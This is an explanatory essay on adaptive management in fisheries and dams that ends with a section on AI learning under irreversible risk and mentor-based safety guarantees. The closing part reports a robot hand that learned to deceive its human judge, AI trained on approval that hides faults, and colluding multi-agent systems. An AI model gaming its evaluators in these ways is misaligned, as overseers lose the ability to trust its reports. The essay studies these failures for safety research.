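Walters proposed varying the spring flows on a planned schedule, for example by pairing each year of extra water with a year of ordinary flow. Slow changes in the ocean would affect both years of a pair about equally, so any difference between them would mostly be due to the extra water. Pairing would also cut the lost power by about half.

The length of the experiment depends on how much survival varies by chance from year to year. Suppose the extra water raises survival by 25%, and chance typically raises or lowers it in any one year by a factor of 1.2. After six pairs of years, or 12 years, the estimated effect would be about twice its standard error. If chance changes survival by a factor of 1.6, the same test would take more than 70 years. The experimenters would therefore do better to measure how many young fish survive the trip downriver than to count returning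 adults, whose numbers also depend on what happened at sea.

Walters called this an obvious win for everyone, which seems too optimistic. In 1991 and 1992 the US government listed several salmon populations from the Snake River, the Columbia's largest tributary, as endangered or threatened. In every ordinary-flow year, the agencies would have had to withhold water they had publicly said these fish needed.

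The Columbia also has many agencies with overlapping responsibilities. Most of the experiments Walters knew were running had one lead agency and a few dedicated people.

### Why officials prefer to wait

The previous section described a trial that would reduce the catch by 3 units a year for five years, with an expected gain of 75 units over the following 25 years. An official who changed jobs after four years would oversee a loss of 12 units and none of the gain.

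Waiting is much safer for that official. Asking for more research sounds responsible, and the problem may correct itself, as when a shortage of young fish turns out to have been caused by a few years of bad weather. Even a short delay may leave the decision to somebody else. Walters concludes that delay is often a rational choice for the person deciding, however strong the evidence for acting, and that producing better analysis can then be a waste of time. The alternative is to make delay riskier for officials through publicity, legislation or lawsuits, which Walters considers a large and dangerous step for a scientist.

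*Governing for Learning* (Johnson and Pine, 2026) argues that organisations also select for this behaviour. If an agency promotes people who follow procedure and avoid conflict, its leaders will eventually be poorly suited to running experiments. The paper gives the current example of smallmouth bass, which may become established below Glen Canyon Dam, upstream of the Grand Canyon, and eat native fish. Officials under pressure may want a single prediction of how bad the invasion will be. Johnson and Pine think it more defensible to set out several possibilities, monitor for signs of each, and say beforehand how the response would change.

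They recommend that agencies reward managers who change course because of evidence, and that each programme keep a record of its predictions, decisions and results. They also want agencies to hire a *decision analyst*, someone with no policy agenda who guides a project from the first model to the actual trial. The analyst would help with one of the three main causes of failure that Walters gave in 2007, a lack of people willing to do all the hard work of planning and running a new programme. The other two were decision makers' unwillingness to admit uncertainty and a lack of resources for monitoring.

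*Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 papers. Of the obstacles for which those papers offered empirical support, 73% concerned the management process itself, 14% concerned laws and institutional structure, and 13% concerned the ecosystem. The process category includes shortages of money and staff, poor leadership and discouraging agency cultures, which are largely the problems that Walters and Johnson and Pine describe, so the review disagrees with them less than it first appears to. The percentages also measure how often papers mention an obstacle, not how many projects it stopped.

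### Conflicts between ecological aims

Walters found that power producers and other commercial river users were often flexible, and that the fiercest arguments were between people defending different ecological values. In the Florida Everglades, the snail kite, an endangered bird of prey, had become abundant in an artificially regulated pool. In the Grand Canyon, peregrine falcons and songbirds had done well after the dam stopped the natural floods, because new plants along the banks supported more insects and so more birds. Restoring the floods might help endangered native fish but remove some of that vegetation.

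An experiment could show how many kites or falcons would be lost to a flood and how many fish would be gained, but not whether the birds or the fish matter more. Better data might therefore not end the argument.

Officials may then choose a compromise that helps nobody. Below the Libby Dam, a modest spring release could be large enough to spoil spawning for the rainbow trout but too small to let the sturgeon spawn. It would also be a poor test of whether a large release would save the sturgeon.

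### When adaptive management is the wrong tool

Some decisions really are unsuitable for this approach. Johnson and Pine recommend using another method if the answer to any of these questions is no:

1. Does the decision maker have the legal authority to deal with the problem?
2. Will the decision come up repeatedly?
3. Can the main groups affected compromise enough to support measurable objectives?
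4. Can managers list the possible actions?
5. Can scientists build plausible models of the response and quantify the uncertainties that affect the choice?
6. Can monitoring track the state of the system and compare the results with the predictions and objectives?
7. Can future decisions change in light of the results?

The second question excludes decisions that managers make only once, because they would have no later chance to use what they learned. The fifth excludes cases where nobody knows enough to list the plausible explanations. The third would probably exclude many of the disputes between defenders of different species, at least until somebody negotiated a settlement.

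The seventh question leaves a loophole, since an agency that doesn't want to change its policy can answer no and avoid learning anything. Johnson and Pine would require written answers, a review by trained staff and a senior manager's signature, which would at least put the refusal on record. They predict that this screening would eliminate most projects that are adaptive only in name, but offer no supporting data.

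### Do people object to being experimented on?

Some evidence supports the Norwegian policymakers' worry about randomisation. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the director had the precautions printed on all the doctors' badges, put up posters, or randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges averaged 3.9, the posters 4.4 and the experiment 2.7. Healthcare workers responded in much the same way.

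The next table gives the share of participants who called each decision inappropriate in seven other scenarios. The last column is the sum of the shares for the two policies.

| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
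| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |

Meyer and colleagues found a significant aversion to the experiment in every scenario except basic income. But Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, pointed out that an experiment contains both policies, so it can offend people who dislike either one. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a trial that serves desserts containing one or the other, even if nobody minds experiments. In the table, objections to the experiment are never much higher than the combined objections to the two policies. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated an average rating of 3.44 for whichever policy each person liked less,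 compared with 3.48 for the experiment.

They also objected to the hospital scenario. Only the participants who read about the experiment learned that the director had two safeguards available and was withholding one from each patient.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, answered the statistical objection by showing the same people both policies and the experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the 1,955 participants rated the experiment lower on average than the policy they liked less. Across all five, 24% objected to the experiment without objecting to either policy. Although 44% ranked the experiment worst, 37% ranked it best.

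Later work has not settled how general experiment aversion is. Mažar and colleagues (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, repeated one of the original studies and found the same aversion, but mostly didn't find it in six studies with altered scenarios. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the new studies had changed many things at once, including the number of hospitals and questions, so nobody can tell which change mattered. It seems likely that a substantial minority of people dislikes experiments as such, but that its size depends heavily on how the experiment is described.

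Officials' fear of admitting doubt has some basis. In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues analysed participants' reasons, only 9.5% said that the experts already knew, or should know, what worked. But some of these participants trusted an expert who imposed an untested policy more than one who admitted to not knowing.

These studies probably explain little of the resistance to experiments in fisheries. They mostly compared two options that people found acceptable, and nobody knew either to be worse than the other. Closing a salmon fishery for three years would cost the fleet money whatever the managers learned.

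### Who pays for the knowledge?

Some proposed experiments deserved to be turned down. To find out whether fishing or the environment was driving the cycle in young Pacific halibut, managers would have had to keep fishing hard while the stock declined. The stock could have recovered anyway if the environment was responsible, but if fishing was responsible, the experiment would have made the decline worse just when managers most needed to fish less. Walters gives this as an example of an experiment with unacceptable costs and risks.

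Rare species raise a similar problem. Walters concedes that management experiments almost always threaten at least a few sensitive species. A population small enough to need legal protection may also be too small to survive a trial that goes wrong.

Institutions also resist experiments because of who bears the cost. The proposal to vary hatchery releases off British Columbia could have cost between $10 million and $100 million a year in lost commercial and recreational fishing. The current generation of fishers would have borne that loss, while most of the benefit would have gone to the next. Ordinary quotas also impose losses without everyone's consent, but managers can say they chose the quota they thought was best, and they can't always say the same of an experiment.

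Randomisation can seem unfair even when the total cost is small. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* argues that if two households are equally poor, it is hard to justify giving money to only one. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some people in the groups that received nothing thought the division was unfair, and emerging evidence indicates that such trials can cause resentment and even conflict. Campbell's lottery answers this objection well when there isn't enough money for everyone, but not when the researchers could have helped both households and left one out for comparison.

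Walters responds to worries about risk by arguing that the policy that managers would follow without an experiment may be dangerous too. Canada never called its northern cod quotas an experiment, but they kept heavy fishing pressure on a declining stock, much as the halibut trial would have done, and included no plan for learning from the result.

Walters makes a similar argument about money. Nuclear power plants on the Hudson River drew in fish larvae with their cooling water. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers, which could have cost as much as $1 billion. The operators could instead have synchronised the plants' refuelling shutdowns, so that fewer larvae died every second year, and checked whether more fish survived in those years. Walters estimated that this experiment would cost several million dollars a year. If there was even a 10% chance that a court or legislature would order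 the towers, the expected cost of carrying on as before was $100 million, enough to pay for 20 years of the experiment at $5 million a year.

This calculation assumes that the experiment would remove the threat of having to build the towers. The experiment might instead have shown that the plants were doing serious harm, which would have made an order to build the towers more likely. The public would benefit from knowing about the harm, but the company would have paid for evidence against itself. Walters admits to not knowing how to persuade a company to take that gamble.

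## What happened where management was run as an experiment?

In a few places, managers accepted the cost of a large experiment. One was Australia's Great Barrier Reef, where by 1990 the authorities had closed some reefs to fishing and left others open. Nobody knew how much difference this made. In *Design of a Large Scale Experiment for Measuring Effects of Fishing*, Walters and Sainsbury (1990) thought that comparing the two groups, the cheapest way to find out, was unlikely to work because fishing pressure changes from north to south and from the coast outwards, and so do many other things that affect fish. They proposed deliberately opening and closing reefs for at least ten years, at a cost of $0.7 million to $2.1 million a year.

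### Opening and closing reefs

Mapstone, Davies and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef*, describe the smaller experiment that followed. It used 24 reefs, six in each of four regions, and treated them in three ways:

| Reefs per region | Before | Treatment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Closed for 10–12 years | None | Still closed |
| 2 | Closed for 10–12 years | Open to fishing for one year | Closed again |
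| 2 | Always open | Extra fishing encouraged for one year | Closed for five years |

In each region, one reef of each treated pair had its year of fishing in 1997 and the other in 1999, so that a single unusual year could not decide the result. The precaution proved sensible, because a cyclone about 1,000 kilometres across and the start of an El Niño coincided almost exactly with the first openings.

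Some conservation groups objected to the plan because it would open closed reefs, and some fishers objected because it would close open ones. The researchers held public meetings and sent out more than 4,000 pamphlets with maps of the reefs under consideration. They eventually won the support of both management agencies, the main organisations of commercial and recreational fishers, and two conservation bodies. But the zoning rules didn't allow the planned openings and closures until the federal parliament amended them in November 1996, eight years after the first research proposal. An international panel then reviewed the experiment before the second round could begin.

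Coral trout is the main catch on these reefs. Before the experiment, research crews in the two southern regions caught legal-sized trout about three times as fast on closed reefs as on open ones. After one year of fishing, catch rates on the newly opened reefs were similar to those on reefs that boats had fished for decades.

Mapstone and colleagues consider this the most convincing evidence that the closures had protected the fish. It isn't conclusive, because a year of intense fishing could also reduce a naturally richer reef to that level. Closing the reefs that had always been open would be a stronger test, but by 2000, when the results end, there were only early signs that fish on those reefs were becoming larger and more numerous.

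In the south, divers counted far fewer large trout during the years of extra fishing, even on reefs that had stayed closed. The drop was steeper on the newly opened reefs, so fishing did have an effect, but anyone comparing only those reefs before and after would have blamed fishing for the whole decline.

The results also varied by region. In the first two weeks of the 1997 opening, observers recorded 2,587 kilograms of coral trout caught at the southernmost site and 12 kilograms near Lizard Island in the north. Few boats worked around Lizard Island, and closed and open reefs there had similar numbers of trout. If the researchers had worked only in that region, they might have concluded that closures don't protect fish.

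Another part of the experiment largely failed. The researchers asked fishers to fish harder on reefs that were already open, but few did, because they would have lost money by staying on a depleted reef to get better data. An earlier plan to subsidise the extra fishing had been dropped because users thought it would produce unrealistic behaviour.

Catch rates of undersized trout rose on the newly opened southern reefs as the large trout disappeared. The rise was too fast for better survival to be the main reason. Large trout chase smaller ones away from baited hooks, so removing the large ones probably made the small ones easier to catch. A manager who saw only the catch records could have mistaken the rise for a surge of young fish.

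The experiment's effect on policy is hard to isolate. The experiment supported the idea that closures work, but the marine park authority was already planning a large expansion of the closed areas to protect examples of every type of habitat. In July 2004 the authority raised the share of the park closed to fishing from 5% to 33%, according to eAtlas' *Line fishing in the Great Barrier Reef*. In 2015 and 2016, divers generally found more than twice as much coral trout by weight on closed reefs as on similar open reefs nearby.

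### Floods in the Grand Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam, completed in 1963, traps most of the sand that the Colorado River used to carry into the Grand Canyon. The sandbars downstream, which provided camping beaches and sheltered water for young native fish, began to wash away. Scientists wanted to know whether an artificial flood could lift sand from the riverbed and rebuild them.

In spring 1996 the dam's operators released about 1,270 cubic metres of water a second for a week. The sandbars grew within days, and many people considered the flood a success. But much of the new sand was gone within months. Measurements showed that a good deal of it had come from the lower parts of existing sandbars rather than the riverbed, so repeating the flood without fresh sand could have used up the supply it was meant to restore.

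Because of that finding, the operators held the next floods, in 2004 and 2008, after tributaries below the dam had delivered new sand, and ran the water for only 60 hours. In 2012 the government adopted a protocol that allowed a flood whenever enough sand had built up, and several floods followed. The bars typically grow after a flood and then erode, so maintaining them requires repeated floods.

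Young rainbow trout survived much better than expected after the March 2008 flood, probably because the water had cleaned the gravel and increased the supply of insects they eat. Few people had wanted this effect. Rainbow trout are not native to the river, and they compete with the humpback chub, a protected native fish, and eat its young. The flood came around the time when trout eggs were in the gravel or about to hatch, and floods in later autumns did not produce a similar boom.

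The chub nevertheless increased in the 2000s, and in 2021 the government changed its status from endangered to threatened. It is hard to say why the chub increased, because the possible causes changed together. Between 2003 and 2006, crews removed many thousands of trout from the main chub habitat as a deliberate experiment, but trout also declined in a stretch where nobody was removing them. Meanwhile, drought had lowered the reservoir, so the dam released warmer water, in which chub grow faster.

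Low water has since created another problem. Smallmouth bass live near the warm surface of the reservoir, and as the surface fell towards the dam's intakes, more of them passed through the dam. The operators held a flood in April 2023 but decided against one in spring 2025, when crews were relining the pipes that carry the extra water and managers were trying to keep the bass from spreading. Nearly thirty years after the first flood, managers know far more about how to build a sandbar, but they still have to decide each time whether the sand is worth the risk to fish and the lost electricity.

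### Four models of the mallard

The United States has used a formal learning procedure to regulate duck hunting since 1995. Each year the Fish and Wildlife Service chooses one of three sets of hunting rules or closes the season. The choice depends on the number of ducks, the number of prairie wetlands that spring, and how much managers trust each of four population models.

*Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2018) explains that the models combine different answers to two questions. The first is whether hunting adds to the number of ducks that die in a year or partly replaces deaths that would have happened anyway. The second is how much crowding reduces breeding.

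Bayes' rule updates the managers' trust in each model, expressed as a weight. The new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the *likelihood*, which measures how probable the observed count was if that model is right. Suppose all four models start at 25%, and the next spring's survey finds 7.4 million mallards. If the difference between a correct model's prediction and the count typically has a standard deviation of 0.6 million, the likelihood is proportional to

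e^(−miss² / (2 × 0.6²))

where the miss is the difference in millions. The predictions below are invented for illustration.

| Hunting deaths | Effect of crowding | Prediction (millions) | Likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to other deaths | Strong | 7.0 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Added to other deaths | Weak | 7.6 | 0.95 | 43% |
| Partly replace other deaths | Strong | 8.2 | 0.41 | 18% |
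| Partly replace other deaths | Weak | 8.8 | 0.07 | 3% |

Dividing each likelihood by their total, about 2.22, gives the new weights. Managers are now 79% confident that hunting adds to other deaths, up from 50%, so they would be somewhat more cautious about a long season. They know much less about crowding. A second year with the same predictions and the same count would raise the leading model's weight only to 52%.

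Learning is also slow because it is passive. For most of the programme's history, the most generous season has looked best under the current weights, so there is little data on what happens when people hunt less.

The programme's original objective was the largest harvest that could be sustained over the long term. Johnson and Pine report that managers came to see this as a poor stand-in for what people valued, which was taking part in hunting and enjoying it. A hunter may prefer a predictable season to a few more ducks. The harvest objective also conflicted with a separate conservation plan's targets for the duck population. A 2012 revision of that plan called for the two programmes to work together, but different authorities still run them.

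Objectives can change because a programme succeeds. Williams and Brown give the example of Florida's alligators, which managers first tried to protect from decline. As the alligators multiplied, complaints about them increased, so the managers switched to keeping the population within 25% of its 1980s level.

Williams and Brown also describe a method of weighting competing objectives and updating the weights with monitoring data, as with the models. But data can't determine how much each objective should count, just as they couldn't resolve the dispute over birds and fish in the Grand Canyon.

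Climate change is a more serious difficulty. Chapman and colleagues note that the population models omit it, which is beginning to limit the method. Bayes' rule can only divide the weight among the models included. If the survey in the example had found 5.5 million mallards, far below every prediction, the first model would have received 95% of the weight despite being off by 1.5 million. Managers could therefore become almost certain of a model that no longer fits the world. They can guard against this by checking how large each model's error is, as well as which model's error is smallest. Adding climate to the models would also help, but it makes the best policy harder to calculate and introduces further uncertainties.

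### Testing a rule in simulated oceans

Managers who can't tell which model is right can look for a rule that works tolerably under all of them. In *management strategy evaluation*, they test the rule on a computer before using it at sea:

1. The scientists build a simulated ocean in which they know the true number of fish.
2. The program generates the data managers would receive from it, including realistic errors.
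3. The proposed rule turns those data into a quota.
4. A simulated fleet takes its catch, which changes the stock, and the next year's data come from the changed stock.
5. After several decades, the scientists record the catches and the state of the stock, and repeat the test in other oceans that fit what they know.

The fourth step makes this a closed loop, in which an error in one year's data affects the quota, the stock and all later data. An ordinary forecast might instead estimate how a given quota would affect the stock.

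Suppose a stock starts at 100 tonnes and gains 12 tonnes a year from growth and young fish. The rule sets the first quota at 15 tonnes and then changes it in proportion to the fleet's catch rate. The stock stops falling once the quota reaches 12 tonnes, which happens when the catch rate is 80% of its starting value. If the catch rate is proportional to the stock, 80 tonnes of fish are left. If it is proportional to the square root of the stock, 64 tonnes are left, and if it is proportional to the stock raised to the power 0.2, only 33 are. The fleet ends up with the same catch and the same catch rate in all three cases, so a manager couldn't use the fleet's records to tell which case applied. Someone testing the rule in advance can see the danger and choose a stricter one.

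Mapstone and colleagues used simulation to compare ways of managing fishing on the Great Barrier Reef. Their model contained nearly 4,000 local populations of coral trout and three fishing fleets. Managers, fishers and conservationists said what they wanted from the fishery, and the researchers tested nine combinations of fishing effort and area closures against those aims.

More closures were the best way to increase the total spawning stock, while less fishing did the most to improve catch rates and the chance of a large fish. Even under the harshest combination, the spawning stock in the open areas stayed above half its unfished level. But commercial effort had already risen by nearly half since 1996, to about the highest level in the tests, and reducing it would benefit only the fishers who were allowed to stay. The researchers couldn't estimate how much those who had to leave would lose.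 They compared fixed levels of fishing and closure, so they tested broad strategies more than a rule that reacts to new data.

Several countries fish southern bluefin tuna, and in the 1990s they disagreed about whether the stock was recovering. In 1998 Japan began catching extra tuna under what it called an experimental fishing programme, which it said would settle the question. Australia and New Zealand objected that the experiment itself threatened the stock. In 1999 an international tribunal ordered all three countries to stop such fishing unless the others agreed or the catch counted against their quotas.

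The countries' joint commission later turned to simulation, and in 2011 it adopted a rule that calculates the total quota from catch rates and a survey of young tuna. The scientists had tuned the rule to give the stock a 70% chance of reaching 20% of its unfished size by 2035. By their 2020 assessment, the stock had already reached 20%, up from about 10% in 2009. The quota also rose, from about 9,400 tonnes in 2011 to more than 20,600 tonnes a year for 2024 to 2026.

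A replacement rule, adopted in 2019, relies less on the fleet because it also uses genetics. Scientists take tissue from adult and young tuna and count how many parent-and-offspring pairs they find. Each young fish has two parents, so if they sample 5,000 adults and 5,000 young from a population with 1 million adults, they should find about

2 × 5,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 50 pairs

Finding 100 pairs would suggest half as many adults. Catch rates are distorted when boats get better at finding fish, but that would not by itself distort this estimate.

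The rule can't be credited with the whole recovery, because the commission had cut quotas before adopting it and there was no second stock managed in the old way for comparison. But the rule set in advance how the countries would respond to good or bad news, which made it harder for each of them to argue for a larger catch whenever the data were uncertain.

### The part played by resource users

In a comment published with Sustainable Fisheries UW's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters estimates that perhaps 10 of 50 attempts to persuade agencies to test their policies led to some change in policy. Agencies took the experimental results seriously in only a few cases, and in all of them fishers or other users had been strongly involved in choosing and evaluating the policies.

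The page describes an experiment by Fujitani and colleagues (2017), who changed the fish populations of 24 lakes by stocking and compared different ways of involving recreational anglers. Anglers who took part in the adaptive management retained more ecological knowledge and were more likely to change their beliefs about stocking. This is better evidence about the effect of involvement than Walters's list of successes, where users may have joined because a project was already going well. However, the results concern what the anglers learned, not whether the lakes ended up with more fish.

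People also have to take part in the tedious work. Walters points to California's marine reserves, where many people helped to choose the sites but few showed much interest in the monitoring needed to tell whether the reserves worked. The fishers at the Great Barrier Reef supported the experiment through their organisations, but mostly wouldn't fish depleted reefs for it.

On the Missouri River, a committee authorised by Congress brought together governments, tribes and other groups after decades of lawsuits. Johnson and Pine report that the committee improved representation and helped planners consider economic concerns. Some members still worked outside it to limit what the recovery programme could do. Participation probably makes an experiment easier to start and its results easier to accept, but it doesn't remove the conflict over who loses.

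### Did experiments bring the fish back?

Many managed fish stocks have recovered. Ray Hilborn and colleagues reported in 2020 that the stocks scientists regularly assess, which supply about half the world's marine catch, were increasing on average. In regions with less developed management, fishing was about three times as heavy and fish were half as abundant.

Experiments can explain little of this, since very few of these stocks were ever part of one. The simpler explanation is that managers reduced fishing. If a stock can replace 15% of its fish each year and the fleet takes 25%, managers can see that a large cut would help without knowing the exact shape of the recruitment curve. Assessments were still important because managers used them to identify which stocks needed cuts and to justify insisting on those cuts.

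The comparison between regions probably overstates what management achieved. Intensively managed places also tend to be richer, with more money for enforcement and more jobs for people who leave fishing. Managers also usually act when a stock is at a low point, so some stocks would have improved anyway, just as Connecticut's road deaths would probably have fallen after 1955 anyway.

Catching fewer fish doesn't always rebuild a stock quickly, either. Northern cod remained scarce for about two decades after Canada closed the fishery, and the Fraser River's sockeye runs showed no lasting increase after managers cut the fleets' share.

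## What changes when a mistake cannot be undone?

Canada planned to close its northern cod fishery for two years, but it stayed closed for 32. The stock survived, so managers could still apply what they had learned. Other mistakes can't be recovered from. Cutting a quota can't bring back an extinct fish, and a driverless car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call any irreparable error a *catastrophe*, however many people it affects. They point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that learners can recover from every error.

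### Why trial and error needs second chances

Suppose a learner must press one of two buttons, A or B. In World 1, A leads to permanent loss and B to permanent gain. In World 2, the outcomes are reversed. The learner cannot tell the two worlds apart before pressing, so it presses A with the same probability, *p*, in both.

- In World 1 it suffers the permanent loss with probability *p*.
- In World 2 it suffers the permanent loss with probability 1 − *p*.

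A learner's chances of failing in the two worlds add up to 1, so every learner has at least a ½ chance of failing in one of them. Tossing a coin gives exactly ½ in both, which is the best any learner can guarantee. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

The learner finds out which world it is in only by pressing a button. Suppose the good button gives a reward of 1 per round and the bad one gives nothing. If the learner can choose again each round, it loses 1 in total by pressing the wrong button first. If the first press is final, it loses 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. A learner required to eventually find the best policy in any possible world is in even more danger. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that such a learner must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

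Small risks also add up. If each trial carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over 100 trials is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total to 1%, the risk per trial would have to be about 0.01%. Surviving 100 trials is limited evidence of safety, because it rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 3% per trial. At 3%, the chance of surviving the next 100 would be about one in 20.

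A small average risk is not enough either. A learner that faces a million trials, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, has a 63% chance of ruin overall. Bounds on the average safety violation, like those for reinforcement learning agents, are therefore of little use here.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy that earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. They assume that the policy works in familiar situations and that its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent can then start with familiar situations and move on to less familiar ones.

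They also prove a limit, using another pair of worlds. Suppose that for 1,000 rounds every situation is at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar. In one world, acting always earns 1. In the other, the reward falls by 1 for each unit of distance, so acting even once earns −999. An agent that never acts avoids that loss but misses out on 1,000 in the first world. A cautious agent can therefore avoid ruin, but where everything is new it may also miss all the benefits. This kind of caution also works only if doing nothing is safe, which isn't true for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

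### Asking a mentor

People usually learn about deadly mistakes from someone who already knows about them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turn this into a formal model. At each step, an agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. If μ₁ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at the first step, μ₂ the chance at the second, and so on, the chance of getting through all T steps is

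μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent should do nearly as well as the mentor by this measure while asking less and less often.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. A version of their proof with numbers filled in shows why. An agent faces a million decisions, each described by a number between 0 and 1. This range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but knowing which action is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

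The positive result needs stronger assumptions:

1. The mentor follows a fixed policy. The agent knows a family of policies that includes it, and the family is simple enough to learn when mistakes are recoverable.
2. What the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The safety lost is at most a constant times the distance between them.
3. The agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.

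The agent predicts what the mentor would do and checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation. If so, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. The first assumption keeps wrong predictions rare, and the check keeps each one from being very dangerous. Together they make the agent's extra risk, compared with the mentor's, shrink towards zero as T grows. The share of steps on which it asks also shrinks.

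The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also seek reward and whose actions affect what they face next. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same situation and then faces the results of the mentor's own choices. This is stricter than the no-regret test, which a fishery manager could pass while depleting the stock.

The share of steps on which the agent asks for help can fall very slowly. If one number is enough to describe a situation, it falls roughly as 1/T^(1/4), or to about 3% over a million steps, ignoring constants. With ten numbers, it falls roughly as 1/T^(1/22) and is still 53% over a million steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and that the third assumption amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

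### When the mentor's knowledge goes out of date

The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it doesn't ensure safety if the mentor becomes unsafe. Suppose the mentor's choices have a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, or 1% over 1,000 steps. The world then changes in response to the agent in ways the mentor doesn't notice, and the risk rises to 0.1% per step, or 63% over 1,000. An agent that matches the mentor perfectly now has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe, even though the theorem still holds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

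If the mentor does notice and gives different advice, the mentor's policy is no longer fixed, so the theorem doesn't apply. The agent asks only about unfamiliar situations. If this year's loan application shows the same income and debts as one from last year, the agent reuses last year's answer, even if brokers have since learned which figures to enter. The agent could count the date as part of the situation, so that familiar situations gradually became unfamiliar again. But then it would have to keep asking about the same kinds of case, and might never become self-sufficient.

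The agent may also lead the mentor into situations that neither has seen before. Ebtekar and Cohen design an agent that has only received rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of, say, −99 is possible. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1, and a 2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to lower it that far. The agent avoids anything new because it makes such a disaster seem possible. They prove that, if the imagined penalty is large enough, the agent will never trigger a disaster that a short computer program could recognise unless a mentor has already done so.

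This relies on the mentors staying safe even when they take over from the agent, and Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers still need to study how feasible that is. A surgeon who takes over halfway through a botched operation may have no safe option left. The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly, and it avoids beneficial novelties as well as dangerous ones. Human mentors might also get out of practice if agents rarely called on them.

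### Problems that stay hidden

A mentor can warn only about dangers that somebody recognises. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that developers can probably deal with AI problems they can see, because engineers are good at trying a design, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. The dangerous cases are those where this process fails.

Learning from feedback can fail because people reward the appearance of success. If a manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, the programmers may stop the software from reporting errors. Wentworth thinks training an AI on human approval has the same effect. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that the human judge would think it had grasped the ball.

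People may also not know what to look for. In Wentworth's example, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and the plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether it can be turned into a bomb.

Finally, the harm may take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have shown what it did to people over decades. If a product's harm takes ten years to appear and its number of users grows by 30% a year, it will have about 14 times as many users when the first ones fall ill as it had at the start.

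The robot hand and leaded petrol are real cases, while the generator is invented. These examples show that the loop can fail, but not how often it will fail for AI. Wentworth thinks it is almost certain to fail for highly advanced AI, and supports this mainly with analogies. One commenter objected that the essay treats iteration as either working or failing, when training on approval fixes some problems and hides others. Asking whether it fixes enough of them seems better, and fits the earlier simulation of a booking chatbot, where fixing one fault produced a subtler one. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems anyway, so safety researchers should concentrate on the hidden ones.

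*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers a more hopeful path, in which developers start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar settings, then carefully improve it until it accepts correction everywhere. But it still argues that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and would probably fail.

### Many systems reacting to one another

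Testing one system at a time can miss dangers that arise between systems. Suppose one bookseller's program always charges 5% more than a rival, and the rival's program always charges 1% less than the first. Each rule looks sensible if the other price doesn't change. Together they raise the price by about 4% a round, which makes it 48 times as high after 100 rounds. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen documented two sellers' programs on Amazon raising the price of a textbook about flies this way to more than $23 million before anyone intervened.

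Somebody could reset that price in a minute. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns of similar loops in financial markets, military decisions and power grids. It groups the possible failures by the systems' goals. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems that should compete may collude. The paper also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another.

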